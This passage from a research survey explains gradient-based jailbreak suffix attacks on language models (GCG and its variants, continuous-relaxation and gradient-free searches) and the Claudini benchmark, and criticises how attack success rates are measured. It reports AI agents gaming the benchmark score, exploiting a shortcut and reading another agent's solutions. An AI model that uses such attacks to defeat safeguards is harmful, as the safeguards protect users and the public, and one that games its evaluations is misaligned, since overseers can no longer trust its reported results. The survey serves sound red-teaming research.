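| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |

PEZ, which also searches over continuous vectors, did about as badly as GBDA. It never made either model produce the exact target string, and it got them to comply with at most 11% of the single requests, even though both methods ran 16 searches per target and kept the best result.

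On Vicuna's exact strings, GCG lowered the loss quickly at first, then made small gains for the rest of the run. Its lead of 11 percentage points on single requests to Llama 2 is modest for a sample of 100. The two universal suffixes each succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, but on Llama 2 their success rates were 84% and 35%. Each of these figures describes one suffix from one search, so a different random seed might have given a noticeably different number.

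In the Llama 2 row for GCG, suffixes tailored to a single request succeeded 56% of the time and the universal suffix 84%. This is surprising, because a suffix for one request should be easier to find than one that has to work on many. Any suffix that works on many requests also works on each of them, so unless the two sets of requests differed greatly in difficulty, a working 20-token suffix must have existed for many of the requests on which the single searches failed. Those searches either never reached one or, as Liao and Sun later found, tested one and discarded it because another suffix had a lower loss.

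Later measurements of GCG's success rate on single requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat vary widely. Zhao and colleagues report 69%, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Xu and colleagues report 54%, along with 98% for Vicuna-7B version 1.5 and 92% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Geisler and colleagues measured 32% with HarmBench's requests and a stricter judge. The 56% figure is therefore best read as specific to one set-up.

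### Where the search stalls

GCG keeps only one suffix after each step and discards the other 511 candidates, including any that were only slightly worse but might have led to a better suffix later. *Breadth Beats Depth* calls the sequence of kept suffixes a trajectory, and proposes starting with many short trajectories instead of a single long one.

A single trajectory can end in a local minimum, where no single swap lowers the loss although a better suffix exists. Take a two-token suffix with these toy losses:

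| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| "red fish" | 2.0 |
| "red whale" | 2.5 |
| "blue fish" | 2.6 |
| "blue whale" | 0.4 |

To get from "red fish" to "blue whale", the search must change both words, and either change alone makes the loss worse. A version of GCG that accepts only improvements stops here. The original version must make a swap even if the loss gets worse, so it might go to "red whale", which is one swap away from "blue whale". But "red fish" is also one swap away, and if the next batch includes it and not "blue whale", the search returns to where it started.

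Such loops occur in practice, mainly with short sequences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find the answers that a reward model, which scores responses during training, rates highest and lowest for questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The original algorithm was prone to loops with sequences of two to five tokens, and a modified version worked better. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a search for the most effective single-token suffix on Vicuna-7B kept switching between tokens without settling on one. The paper attributes this to GCG's random sampling, and uses the tokens chosen most often over 100 steps instead of the last one.

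With longer prompts, GCG's results can also vary by chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt on each of 50 features, chosen to include many difficult ones. The gap between the best and worst of the three runs was typically 20% of the strongest activation the feature had shown on ordinary text. Starting from text the model had generated itself gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. For the most resistant models in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, the search sometimes needed a handmade starting suffix.

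GCG also directs some of its search to the wrong positions, because it gives every position the same chance of a change, even where the current token is already good. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that, over 1,000 steps of GCG, the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entry was positive. The formula for the predicted change suggests why. The term $g_{c,i}$ doesn't affect how tokens rank within a position, but it varies between positions, and a positive value adds to the predicted fall in the loss. GCG ignores this term, so it doesn't use that information when choosing which token to replace.

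The last problem arises when the attacker turns the finished tokens back into text. Suppose the search finds a suffix containing the tokens "sun" and "flower", with a loss of 0.3. When the attacker pastes the suffix into a chat window, the two tokens become "sunflower", which the tokenizer may read as one token. The model then receives a different sequence, whose loss might be 2.1, and the attack fails.

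Programs guard against this by decoding each candidate into text, tokenizing it again and dropping it if the tokens have changed. The version that Geisler and colleagues describe skips this filter if it would reject the entire batch, so that the search can continue. Many programs have checked only the suffix by itself. If the request ends in "sun" and the suffix begins with "flower", the suffix passes the check, but the two can still merge where they meet. The same can happen where the suffix meets the chat template.

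*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for such attacks, checks the whole conversation at once for token sequences that typed text cannot produce. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than the older checks. The extra cases appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some runs they made up as much as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks. Together with other tokenization fixes, such as correct spaces and end-of-turn tokens, the stricter check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and algorithm.

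## Other search methods, and how they compare at equal compute

Researchers have tried to improve on GCG by choosing or testing its single-token swaps differently, by replacing tokens with continuous mixtures during the search, and by searching without the gradient. Most of their papers report an advantage over GCG, but they use different models, settings and amounts of compute. *Claudini* ran 33 methods with the same compute budget, and some of the newer ones did no better than GCG with well-chosen settings.

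### Refinements of coordinate search

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead. Their method, MAC, ranks the replacement tokens by

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$ sets how much of the old average to keep. Setting $\mu$ to 0 gives GCG. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.6, the average entry for "ship" is −1 and the new gradient gives it +1. The updated entry is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, so one contrary gradient doesn't rule the token out.

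Averaging should help most when the gradient fluctuates, as it does in a universal search that works through its requests one at a time. In short searches on Vicuna-7B, the best setting raised the success rate on single requests from 75.0% to 76.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For universal suffixes, the average success rate rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, but this gain is also uncertain because it rests on five runs, with standard deviations of 9 percentage points for GCG and 15 for MAC.

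Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, change how the gradient is computed. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m).$$

The skip connection passes the input $z_m$ through unchanged, and $R_m$ is the correction added to it. During the backward pass, the gradient flows along both paths and the two parts add up. LSGM halves the part that comes through the correction. If the skip connection contributes −2 to an entry of the gradient and the correction contributes +1.5, that entry is normally −0.5, but LSGM changes it to −1.25.

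In most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from the skip connections and the corrections pointed in conflicting directions. When Li and colleagues changed a random suffix token and traced the effect on the loss, the skip connections carried much more of it than the corrections. Halving the gradient from the corrections raised the rate of exact matches to the target string from 54% to 72%, and the success rate on requests from 38% to 62%. Reducing the gradient from the skip connections instead lowered both rates to 0%.

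A companion change, LILA, works on the model's internal vector for a single token in a middle layer. It replaces the gradient there with the direction in which the search has moved that vector since the start, to encourage further movement that way. Applying this to a whole layer reduced the share of cases that produced the exact string to 44%, but applying it to a single token raised the share to 70%. LSGM and LILA together produced the exact string in 87% of cases and succeeded on 68% of requests. These searches tested only 20 candidates per step and took 3 minutes each. GCG with its usual 512 candidates took 85 minutes, produced the exact string in 60% of cases and succeeded on 44% of requests. A more accurate gradient can therefore greatly reduce the number of candidates a search needs to test.

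Li and colleagues also measured how much success rates vary between suffixes produced by the same method. They used each method to optimise ten universal suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 requests, then tested the suffixes on 510 other requests. GCG's suffixes succeeded on 0.4% to 55.8% of the test requests, averaging 26.7%. Those from the combined method succeeded on 35.2% to 86.9%, averaging 60.3%. Because the ranges overlap, a comparison of one suffix per method could have put GCG ahead.

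Instead of improving the gradient, Zhao and colleagues reduce the cost of each test. Their method, probe sampling, uses a small draft model, in most of their experiments GPT-2, to screen the candidates. At each step, the draft model computes the loss of every candidate while the attacked model does so for a small random sample. The method then compares how the two models rank the sample:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

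where $k$ is the size of the sample and $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. The score is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. The attacked model then tests only the draft model's best $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates, where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ a fixed number.

If the sample has four candidates and the two models' rankings differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2, so $\alpha$ is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. With a batch of 512 and $R = 8$, the attacked model then tests about 6 more candidates. If one ranking were the reverse of the other, it would test 64 more. The method recalculates $\alpha$ at every step because the draft model's rankings may match the attacked model's more closely for variants of some suffixes than for others.

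On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling reduced the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. Adding simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse suffix, reduced it to 1.6 seconds. The success rate was 69% for GCG, 81% with probe sampling and 74% with both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helps a search that otherwise follows one objective too greedily. The success rate fell to 57% when Flan-T5 replaced GPT-2 as the draft model.

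TAO, the attack by Xu and colleagues, first shortlists tokens whose embeddings lie in the right direction. GCG draws evenly from its shortlist, whereas TAO favours tokens with a larger predicted fall in loss, $S$. It chooses each token with a probability proportional to $e^{S/\gamma}$, so a lower temperature $\gamma$ makes the preference stronger. If the shortlist held only two tokens, with predicted falls of 3 and 2, TAO would choose the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 2.

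Xu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for TAO on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. GCG had its lowest success rate of the three on Llama 2, at 54%, and MAC reached 56% there. But TAO also uses a different loss, which penalises refusals and then harmless continuations of the target opening, so these figures don't isolate the effect of choosing tokens differently.

Two proposals from 2026 keep the existing token scoring and change other parts of the attack. *Breadth Beats Depth* runs short searches and continues only from promising suffixes, which it selects partly by how many requests they already work on. It reports higher success rates in less time for several variants of GCG. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested where in the prompt the adversarial tokens should go. They inserted five tokens at every possible position in 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat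 and ran 100 steps of GCG for each position. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. SlotGCG therefore inserts a trial token at each position, measures the model's attention to it just before the response, and spreads the adversarial tokens over the highest-scoring positions. It raised the success rates of GCG-based attacks by 14% on average.

### Continuous relaxation and the rounding problem

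All these methods still have to test whole-token swaps. Continuous relaxation avoids this by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. The mixture is a list of weights $w_v$, one for each vocabulary entry, that add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_v w_v e_v.$$

The weights in each mixture of tokens can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient at every position at once, as attacks on images do. But the attacker needs real tokens at the end, so they usually round each mixture to its highest-weighted token.

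The toy loss used earlier for GCG, $(u-1)^2 + (v-1)^2$, shows how rounding a mixture of tokens to a single token can fail. Suppose the vocabulary contains "tide" at (2, 0), "mast" at (0, 2) and "ship" at (1, 0.5). An equal mixture of "tide" and "mast" has its embedding at (1, 1), where the loss is 0. Rounding it to either word gives a loss of 2, the same as the starting token "the" at (0, 0), so the search has made no progress with real tokens. The best token available is "ship", with a loss of 0.25, but it has no weight in the mixture.

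Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded optimised mixtures of tokens directly to single tokens. Most of the mixtures spread their weight over many tokens, so the nearest single token was far away.

GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimises a probability distribution over the tokens at each position. At every step it adds random noise to the tokens' scores and converts them into weights, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the model's input is close to real text. After the search, the attacker draws sequences from the distribution until one works. GBDA reduced the accuracy of a BERT-based news classifier from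 95.1% to 2.5%.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence may fail even when the optimised loss is low. The noise makes each draw close to a single token, but nothing forces the distribution to concentrate on one token. If two tokens remain equally likely at each of 20 positions, the distribution covers 2^20, or about a million, sequences. Misleading a classifier may be easy enough that many of these sequences work. Making a chatbot begin with a particular phrase is harder, which may explain GBDA's poor results against Vicuna.

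PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step, it rounds the copy to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded copy. Suppose one token is at 0 on a line, another is at 1, and each update moves 0.2 towards 1. A search that started each step from the rounded value would move to 0.2 and return to 0 every time. The copy in PEZ reaches 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which rounds to the token at 1.

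PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt's embeddings, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, and applies it to the copy. Wen and colleagues took this idea from the training of neural networks with binary weights, and used it mainly to find text prompts that reproduce a given picture. The drawback for harder searches is that the gradient at a token may be a poor guide once the copy has moved away from it, for example when the token is at 0 and the copy has reached 0.4.

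Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, let the model process mixtures of tokens but limit how mixed they can become. After each gradient step, a projection moves the weights to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For example, it turns (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) into (0.75, 0.25, 0), dropping one token. A second projection concentrates the remaining weight, perhaps to (0.9, 0.1, 0). The program then rounds each mixture to a single token, computes the loss for the resulting sequence and keeps the best sequence found so far. In one search on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

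Geisler and colleagues' version of projected gradient descent (PGD) tests one rounded sequence per step, rather than hundreds like GCG, so its steps are faster. On Vicuna-7B, it ran 28.2 steps per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. After 60 seconds per request, the success rates were 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. But the researchers note that PGD can run for many steps before it finds a better sequence of real tokens, so rounding still limits its progress.

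Hu and colleagues' method, ADC, makes the limit depend on progress. Each mixture may contain about

$$S = e^{m}$$

tokens, where $m$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. For the three-token target "Ahoy, sailor", this allows about 20 tokens per position while all three predictions are wrong, between 2 and 3 when one is wrong, and a single token when all are right. If $S$ is 1.2 and there are 20 positions, four of them keep two tokens and the other 16 keep one. Rounding should then cost little, because the mixtures are already almost real tokens by the time the search has solved the problem.

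ADC also updates the weights directly, whereas GBDA calculates them from scores through the softmax function. With softmax, a token whose weight is close to zero has a gradient close to zero, so it can hardly return to the mixture, but direct updates allow it to return. ADC runs 16 searches in parallel, each for up to 5,000 steps, to avoid depending on one lucky start. Hu and colleagues estimate that the total computation is 93% of that of a standard GCG run.

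### Search without gradients

Gradient-free methods need only a score for each candidate, so they also suit a black-box attacker who receives output token probabilities. The simplest is random search, which changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the loss falls.

Beam search builds a sequence from left to right. With a beam of two, the search might hold the partial suffixes "old" and "red", try three next words for each, and keep the best two of the six results. BEAST, a 2024 attack, uses a similar method. An ordinary beam search never changes a word it has already placed, so a poor early choice stays in the suffix.

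A genetic algorithm keeps a population of suffixes and combines the better ones. From "red fish swims" and "old whale sleeps" it might produce "red whale sleeps", then change a word at random. AutoDAN uses a genetic search to write readable prompts. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it succeeded on 96% of requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct and 26% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Giving up the gradient saves very little computation. *Claudini* approximates a forward pass as two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass as four. The gradient needs one of each, so it takes as much computation as testing three candidates. In a GCG step that tests 512, this adds 0.6% to the computation and produces a much better shortlist than random selection from the whole vocabulary.

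### The same budget for 33 methods

The *Claudini* benchmark gave each method 10^17 floating-point operations to find 15 adversarial tokens that, with no other text, would make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The five models date from 2023 and 2024 and have roughly two to eight billion parameters. For a seven-billion-parameter model, testing one candidate sequence takes about 2 × 7 billion × 25 operations, so the budget allows about 286,000 tests, or about 550 steps of GCG at its usual settings.

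The table gives the average loss on targets not used to develop or tune the methods. I-GCG is Li and colleagues' approach. The version in the first row uses LSGM, the change to the gradient, without LILA. Xu and colleagues use the name I-GCG for a different method, which Claudini lists as MC-GCG. A program or an AI agent had adjusted the methods in the last three rows.

| Search method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3 | Average |
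|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| TAO | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
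| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Agent-designed (v82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Claudini defines the loss as a sum over the target, but these values only make sense as averages per token. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token. GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% per target token, and the 1.85 in the last row corresponds to about 16%.

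BEAST's loss of 11.34 on Llama 2 is therefore worse than giving every token equal probability. This can happen because a language model puts most of its probability on sensible text, leaving very little for random tokens. The other gradient-free methods, random search and a genetic algorithm, also did badly, with average losses of 12.33 and 10.51. This fits the calculation that the gradient is well worth the small amount of compute it takes. But the results for GBDA and PEZ show that the gradient is not enough by itself. PGD and ADC control how mixed the tokens become, and both came within 0.04 of GCG's average loss.

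The averages hide large differences between models. ADC has the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, or a probability of about 76% per target token. On Qwen-2.5-7B its loss is 8.62, which is worse than GCG's and corresponds to a probability of about 0.02%. Testing ADC on only one of these models would therefore give a misleading impression of how well it works. TAO and I-GCG-LSGM have almost the same average loss, but TAO does much better on Gemma-7B and much worse on Qwen.

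At equal compute, a search can run more steps on a smaller model because each test takes less compute. The same budget allows several times as many tests on Gemma-2-2B as on a model with seven billion parameters. This may be one reason why GCG and closely related methods did so well on Gemma-2-2B.

### The effect of tuning

The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, giving each 100 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, such as the number of candidates per step. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, which is as good as untuned TAO and almost as good as untuned I-GCG-LSGM. GCG improved on all five models, including the four that weren't used for tuning. Attack papers usually compare a new method with carefully chosen settings against GCG with its defaults, so gains they attribute to the new algorithm may come from the settings.

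Tuning did not help every method. It reduced ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89, so ADC's average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. TAO's average loss also rose slightly. Settings can overfit to particular targets as well as to particular models. The best tuned configuration, a version of I-GCG, had a loss of 1.41 on the Qwen targets used for tuning and 2.24 on new ones.

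### Search algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* then gave the same problem to AI agents that could write and run code. They had to write a better search algorithm and were not allowed to write a suffix directly. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of all 33 methods. It repeatedly proposed a variant, programmed it, tested it on five random targets and used the result to plan the next one. After 100 such experiments, on Qwen, then Llama 2, then Gemma-7B, its two best methods averaged 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method by human researchers.

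That advantage did not extend to Llama 2, where the two methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 3.05 for tuned GCG and 4.15 for default GCG. A likely cause is that both methods build on ADC, which was already weak on this model. Unfamiliarity with Llama 2 can't be the reason, because the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on it, whereas the tuned GCG settings came from Qwen.

Most of the progress came from combining published ideas. The decisive step was the sixth variant, which combined ADC with Li and colleagues' change to the gradient. Much of the rest came from adjusting settings. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, independently found the same combination and reached a loss of 0.24 on Qwen, compared with 0.26 for Claude's method. Both agents used fewer parallel searches than ADC's usual 16 and softened the change to the gradient.

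Starting with the library of earlier methods led to much lower losses. When Opus began with only GCG and internet access, it found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it, but its best loss on the development targets was still 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

Most of the agents' new ideas were ways to escape local minima. One variant replaced random tokens whenever a search stopped improving, and a later one returned to the best mixture found so far before doing so. Another method, which Claude developed against a safety classifier, extends a published technique for changing several tokens at once. It ranks the best single swaps and also tests the top two together, the top three together, and so on up to seven. In the earlier toy example, this would change "red fish" to "blue whale" in one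 step, which no single swap can do.

Some of the lower losses came from gaming the score. In a run against the safety classifier, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 variants. It then used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and started new searches from the best suffix found in earlier ones. These tricks cut the recorded loss from 1.19 to 0.03 but didn't help on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent working on the same processors, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

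GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut in the random-target task. The ten-token target fits inside the 15-token input, so GPT-5.5 put the target in the starting input, which is similar to asking the model to repeat a phrase. This reduced the loss on new Qwen targets to 0.04. The researchers excluded the result because it doesn't measure how well an algorithm searches. But it proves that inputs with almost no loss exist for these targets, so the much higher losses of the ordinary methods on Qwen must come from poor searching. The same is true of failures on the test cases that Carlini and colleagues built in 2023, which were guaranteed to have solutions.

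### Limits of the comparison

The benchmark removed many features that attacks use to get past refusals, such as extra weight on the first target token, penalties for refusals, handwritten prompt templates and scores from a judge. Its random search, for example, comes from an attack that also used an elaborate template and a starting suffix prepared for each model. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank does not mean a method is a weak attack.

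SlotGCG mainly works by choosing positions inside a request, but the benchmark has no request. The adapted version spent half of its tokens on a fixed random filler and looked for good positions within it. Its average loss was 11.24, much worse than GCG's, although Jeong and colleagues found that SlotGCG improved GCG on real requests. The adapted REINFORCE objective had no judge and instead rewarded responses for matching the random target. A model almost never produces random tokens by chance, so the rewards gave the search little guidance, and its average loss was close to 16.

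A method can also rank well here without producing usable attacks. The searches could use any token in the vocabulary, including control tokens that a chatbot's users cannot enter. A good rank also doesn't mean that the model produced the target. Greedy decoding is certain to produce a ten-token target only if the average loss per token is below 0.069, a tenth of the 0.69 limit for the whole target. Even on Qwen, the best agent-designed method averaged 0.27, about four times the per-token limit.

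## How an attack success rate is measured

A program can compute the loss directly from the model's probabilities, but an attack success rate also depends on choices the experimenter makes: which requests to test, how much searching and how many tries to allow, how the model selects its tokens, how many responses to count, and how to judge them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and concluded that the papers' results could not be meaningfully compared.

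Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common form of the measure as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K\right].$$

$q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A request adds 1 to the sum if the judge marks any of its $K$ responses a success. The result is the one-shot rate when $K=1$ and the any-of-$K$ rate when $K$ is larger.

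Suppose someone sends a model four different requests for a weather forecast in pirate speech, five times each. The four requests get 5, 1, 0 and 0 responses in pirate speech. Six of the 20 responses succeed, so the expected one-shot rate is 30%. The any-of-5 rate is 50%, because two of the four requests succeeded at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat any attack success rate as an estimate of how likely the attack is to succeed on the kind of request people care about, judged by a correct standard of success. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities.

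### The requests

A success rate means little if the model had no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 attacks. Even without an attack, the one-shot success rate was 31% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 52% for Vicuna-7B. Some requests were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's usage policy at the time, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many requests asked only whether the model could help with something.

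Other sets have different faults. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, ask for the same kind of instructions. MaliciousInstruct, another common set, includes a question about a product that is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. For their own benchmark, Souly and colleagues chose 313 distinct requests that the leading models of the time refused and whose answers a person could check.

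The choice of prompt set can change a result considerably. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, ran the same attacks on the same model with the same judge. The model did not refuse 58.1% of the prompts based on MaliciousInstruct, compared with 42.8% of those based on AdvBench. Adjusting for the topics of the requests reduced the gap from 15.3 to 11.4 points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

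### One response or 392

The main example in the critique by Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies a model's sampling settings. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gives only a slightly lower rate than judging every response, so the 89% is in effect the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded. GCG ran for 500 steps per request, and the judge then assessed a single response to the final suffix, so the 31% is based on one response per request.

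If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this is 0.98. A request that succeeds 1% of the time therefore almost always counts as a success under the first rule and almost never under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other.

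Either rule can be right for a particular attacker. An any-of-$K$ rate describes the chances of someone who can resend a request until a useful answer appears, but someone who plants a sequence in an email may get only one try. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging the responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during optimisation. This might raise GCG's success rate a lot, as trying every candidate suffix did for Liao and Sun.

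Even when both attacks generate the same number of responses, GCG uses more computation. It also has to test hundreds of candidate suffixes at every step, while Generation Exploitation only generates text.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the number of responses each attack may use can reverse which one ranks higher. On Vicuna-7B, they compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five under the new limit, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

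### Resampling the unmodified request

Repeated tries only help if the responses differ. Under greedy decoding, which HarmBench uses, the same prompt should always give the same response. When a model samples its tokens instead, the temperature setting, $T$, controls how much the responses vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a refusal has a probability of 0.9 and a compliant opening 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25.

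The paper on Generation Exploitation concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature.

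Suppose, for example, that a model always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight. Its one-shot and any-of-49 rates are both 20%. If it instead complies with each of the ten requests one time in five, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Raising the temperature had a similar but milder effect. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more requests had at least a small chance of success, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries.

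Resampling can therefore achieve a high success rate without changing the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat unmodified, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses was judged a success. Chu and colleagues had also counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, and their best attack reached 88% on this model, while most of the others reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were harmless, so 83% probably overstates how often resampling obtains forbidden content.

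Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 AdvBench requests and a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to a list of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a larger language model. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Resampling therefore also raised the success rate at an ordinary temperature, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge.

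Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack reported with an any-of-$K$ rate should have to achieve a higher rate than $K$ responses to the unmodified request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results both with and without attacks. On average, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the rate without attacks was more than half the rate with them. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the form of the attacks or failed to interpret the altered requests.

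### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true one-shot success rate. The judge correctly passes a share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly passes a share of the failures, the false positive rate (FPR). Real successes are a share $\alpha$ of all responses and failures the remaining $1-\alpha$, so the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

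In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. On the second model's responses, the rates are 0.76 and 0.16, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. The judge's errors alone make the first model look 14 percentage points more vulnerable.

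Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For both models this gives 0.30/0.60, a true rate of 50%. But the correction requires people to label a sample of responses for each model and attack, because one pair of error rates will not fit them all.

False positives inflate the success rate more when an attack counts as successful if any one of many responses does. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of recording at least one success when a model refuses a request 392 times. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, which makes the effect smaller.

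### Word lists, classifiers and model-based judges

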